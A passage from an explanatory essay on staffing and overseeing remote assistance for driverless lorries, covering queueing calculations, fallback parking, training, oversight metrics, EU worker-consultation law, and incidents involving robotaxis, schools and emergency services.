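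chance of waiting = *W* ÷ (*S* + *W*)

*W* = (*a*ᶜ ÷ *c*!) × *c* ÷ (*c* − *a*)

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

For three agents, *W* is (8 ÷ 6) × 3 = 4 and *S* is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so the chance is 4 ÷ 9, or 44%.

| Agents | Chance of waiting | Average wait over all requests | One request in 100 waits longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 80 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 17% | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |
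| 5 | 6% | 4 seconds | 1 minute 47 seconds |

Five agents seem to be enough, but the result is sensitive to handling time. If agents need an extra minute to connect and take in the scene, the chance of waiting rises from 6% to 16%. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), a study of remotely driven lorries, allows up to three minutes for taking over a vehicle and adds rest periods between tasks. Staffing five desks day and night takes 840 hours a week, or 24 people each spending 35 hours at a desk, before accounting for holidays and training.

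The haulier also needs a separate fleet manager. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites the argument that one person can't watch a whole fleet and help a single vehicle at the same time, because building situation awareness takes too much attention. The haulier also shouldn't assume that an agent can help two lorries at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment on remote control at road works, tests operators with parallel requests because switching between vehicles itself impairs performance.

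A car joining a motorway goes unsupervised if nobody is free at that moment, so Erlang C's assumption that a late answer is still useful does not hold in this case. In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) simulated a day's traffic at 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties. Remote supervision needed over 99% fewer people than a supervisor in every car, and pooling staff across counties helped further. The simulation tested only whether a supervisor would be free, not whether that person would prevent a crash.

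Under the formula that Hickert and colleagues use, if the haulier had five agents, none would be free for 3.7% of its requests. Reducing that share to below one in 10,000 would take ten agents, twice as many as the haulier needs if its lorries can wait safely.

### When requests multiply by ten

Now suppose a snowstorm raises the rate to two requests per lorry per hour. Handling them all would take 20 agents, but five agents can answer only 100 requests an hour. If every lorry stands still until it gets an answer, about 95 lorries will have stopped after half an hour. The number of stopped lorries settles at about 150, because the 50 still moving then send requests as fast as the agents can answer them. By that point, a lorry waits nearly an hour and a half for an answer.

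The haulier would need 28 agents to bring the chance of waiting back to 6%, but it can't find 23 more trained people in a few minutes. Even 28 might be too few, because the formula assumes that requests from different lorries are independent. If a motorway closure triggers requests from 50 lorries at once, five agents need half an hour to answer them all.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, developed a staffing method for requests that arrive in batches. In their example, one vehicle sends many simulated versions of the road ahead to many people at once, and they note that disasters also produce large batches. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that no jurisdiction requires one remote operator for each vehicle, so a few people could be responsible for a large fleet. That saves money on ordinary days but leaves few spare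 operators when many vehicles need help at once.

This is why the fallback state must not depend on an agent's answer. If the haulier had designed its lorries to wait in the lane for an agent, because an agent answers 99% of requests within two minutes, the storm would leave dozens of them blocking the motorway. Each lorry has to be able to leave the road and park by itself. The haulier must also check that there is enough room, since a rest area with space for ten lorries cannot hold 40. It could limit how many lorries it sends along each stretch.

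The haulier can also reduce the demand for help. In a letter published with Interiano's, the robotaxi company Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, takes vehicles out of service, calls in more staff or moves requests to another centre. To restore normal waiting times in the storm with five agents, the haulier could keep only 20 lorries on the road. It should decide beforehand when to take lorries off the road, so that a fleet manager under pressure to deliver doesn't have to argue for it at the time.

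### The screen, the training and the log

To handle a road closure, an agent needs live video, a map, the lorry's planned path and the reason for the software's low confidence. The agent also needs to be able to answer "I can't tell", which should keep the lorry parked. An agent who can answer only "yes" or "no" has to guess when a van hides the sign.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which monitoring can fail: the information is missing, the person doesn't notice it, or the person misinterprets it. The haulier can choose the right remedy by identifying which failure occurred. A second camera helps if the van hid the sign, while training helps if the agent saw the sign but didn't know what it meant.

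The company letters describe useful training methods. Waymo has agents practise on recordings of real events and recertifies them every six months. May Mobility builds new simulations from requests that its staff handled badly. The haulier should also rehearse the whole arrangement before the first driverless journey, for instance with a simulated storm at 4 a.m. and a failed data link.

The log should record when the lorry sent a request, what the agent saw and answered, and what the lorry then did. Gaube and colleagues suggest that different people use these records over different periods. Agents deal with the current request, engineers look for patterns over weeks, and a compliance officer checks the arrangement against the law. The haulier should revise its staffing and list of decisions after a near miss, a software update or a new route, since each can change how often lorries send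 requests and what those requests are about.

### How to tell whether oversight works

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | What a poor result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong proposals that agents reject | Planted errors | Automation bias, or a poor view of the scene |
| Share of correct proposals that agents reject | A second review of rejected proposals | Distrust, or a confusing display |
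| Wait for the slowest 1% of requests | The log | Too few agents, or requests that arrive together |
| Share of lorries that park safely without an answer | Drills and the log | A fallback that depends on the control room |

The haulier has to look at the first two measures together. An agent who rejects everything catches every error but also stops every lorry.

The haulier plants an error by replaying a recorded scene in which the software's proposal is wrong. No real lorry acts on the agent's answer. The haulier's lorries send about 960 requests a day, so ten planted scenes a day would add about 1% to the work and produce about 300 tests a month. If agents caught all 300 errors, the haulier could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of such errors. With 50 tests and no misses, it could be equally confident only that they miss fewer than about 6%. Both results apply only to the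 kinds of error the haulier thought to plant.

Targets can undermine these measures. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time, which is better than judging them on speed alone. It also suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has retrained. This keeps a struggling agent away from live traffic, but it may discourage agents from reporting errors that nobody else has noticed. Aurora promises not to punish staff who report fatigue or safety concerns. The haulier could combine the two approaches by retraining people after serious mistakes and protecting those who report their own.

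### Who has a right to take part?

The people who work with a system often know things that its designers don't. Former drivers could tell the haulier which lay-bys fill up by nine in the evening, and control room staff could tell it whether they can understand a scene in time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing oversight tools, describes the work design of oversight as overlooked but critical. Work design includes shifts, breaks and targets, in which staff have an obvious interest.

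EU law gives these people fewer rights than their knowledge would justify. Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, but it does not have to consult them. This duty will apply to Annex III systems from December 2027. It would cover software that scores the haulier's agents, but not the lorries' driving software, because vehicle law governs that. A separate 2002 directive requires larger employers to consult staff representatives on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised, whether or not AI is involved.

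The Platform Work Directive goes further for delivery and ride-hailing platforms, which must inform and consult the representatives of their employed workers before introducing or substantially changing automated monitoring or decision-making systems. The representatives can choose an expert to help them, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in that country and the cost is proportionate. This help matters because a courier may know that deadlines have become tighter but be unable to show which software change caused it. Platforms must also involve workers' representatives when they evaluate their systems every two years.

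Members of the public have a weaker position. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who may be affected, the likely harms, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. A city bus company that ranks its drivers with software would have to do the assessment, but an ordinary haulier would not. The Act's recitals suggest involving representatives of affected groups but do not require it.

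Like Article 86, Article 27 leaves out systems for managing road traffic. A city could therefore let AI shorten the green phase at a pedestrian crossing without carrying out this assessment or consulting people who walk slowly. Excluding urgent changes would make sense, but a city usually plans new traffic lights months ahead and has time to consult them.

At sea, the IMO's voluntary MASS Code is more specific about operators. Under paragraph 9.12.2, remote operators should be "actively involved" in validating a system in realistic scenarios before it gets its certificates. This is the right time to involve them because the manufacturer can still change a confusing screen. The paragraph doesn't cover who chooses the operators, so a company could pick its most experienced staff and learn little about how a new recruit would cope at night.

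The haulier could go beyond its legal duties with a plan like this:

| Who | When | What they can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry drivers | When the haulier lists decisions and stopping places | Knowledge of the routes |
| Control room staff | From the first screen designs to the final tests | Whether they can understand and answer in time |
| Workers' representatives | Before the haulier sets shifts, targets and monitoring | How the rules affect behaviour |
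| Police and fire services | Before a route opens, then every year | How to reach, stop and move a lorry |
| Schools near the depots | Before a route opens and when bus times change | When and where children cross |

### What participation has changed

Dockworkers have had more influence over automation than most transport workers, largely because they can close a port. In October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work for three days at ports on the US East and Gulf coasts in a dispute over pay and automation. The six-year contract that followed keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, which works without human interaction. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment if they protect jobs.

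Such a contract secures a job for a person but does not ensure effective supervision. A port could comply by putting someone at a screen with too little time or information to prevent an accident. Unions that bargain over staffing could also ask for limits on how many machines one person supervises, which would protect both jobs and safety.

Bargaining can let new machinery go ahead with a union's agreement, as it did on the US West Coast docks. In 1960, employers there won wide freedom to introduce new equipment in return for paying into a fund for dockworkers.

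In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered an employer to suspend several AI tools because it had started a pilot before it finished consulting its works council. The employer regarded the pilot as a test, but the court treated it as a first stage of introducing the tools because staff were already using them. The ruling affected when the employer could use the tools, not how they worked. Timing still matters, because a works council has little influence once a company has trained its staff and signed the contracts.

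Schools and emergency services have mostly become involved with robotaxis after something went wrong. Austin's school district recorded at least 19 cases in which Waymo's cars broke the law around school buses, according to *Senate Report*, an article in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. The violations continued after Waymo's recall. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off pupils, but the company refused.

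The district's evidence was valuable because its bus cameras recorded violations that caused no crash, which a company that mainly investigates collisions could overlook. But the district could only ask for a restriction, not impose one, so although its evidence led to a recall, it had no control over the risk to its pupils.

By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged dozens of cases in which driverless cars got in the way of its work, but a state regulator approved a large expansion of robotaxi services anyway. A week later, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, and California's motor vehicle department told Cruise to halve its fleet. School Bus Fleet reports that in Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo car.

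California's rules now give emergency services some direct control over autonomous vehicles. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, manufacturers must answer first responders within 30 seconds, give them access to a manual override and update their plans for working with them every year. Local emergency officials can also order a company to move its vehicles out of an area. This last power is probably the most useful, because one order can clear a street without an officer dealing with each car.

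The 30-second limit would affect the haulier's staffing. With five agents and an ordinary queue, about 3.6% of calls would wait longer than that, and far more would during a storm. The haulier should give emergency services a separate line or answer their calls first.

### Does consultation delay safer technology?

If driverless lorries are safer than human drivers, delaying them for consultation can lead to crashes that they would have prevented. If the haulier's lorries would prevent two injury crashes a year, a three-month delay would lead, on average, to half an additional injury crash. This is a serious objection to consultation, and Waymo's record with cars strengthens it, although nobody has comparable evidence for a large fleet of driverless lorries.

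But much of the delay is avoidable. The California DMV requires 500,000 miles of testing at each phase for heavy vehicles. Ten test lorries that each cover 500 miles a day would need 100 days to complete one phase, and the developer can consult drivers, control room staff and fire services during that time. Deadlines also limit delay. French law normally gives a works council one month to deliver its opinion, or two if it brings in an expert, and the employer can go ahead even if the opinion is negative.

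The objection is strongest against a veto unrelated to safety. A ban on fully automated port equipment applies even if the equipment would injure fewer people. Dockworkers have good reason to bargain over their livelihoods, but the public should know whether a rule protects jobs or lives. Urgent safety fixes shouldn't have to wait for consultation. If the haulier discovers that its lorries misread a type of barrier, it should restrict or correct them at once and discuss the change with staff afterwards.

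Consultation can also save time later. A fire service might point out before launch that a parked lorry would block its only access to a tunnel, and the haulier can then choose another stopping place in an afternoon. If the haulier learns this during a fire, the authorities may take the whole fleet off the road.
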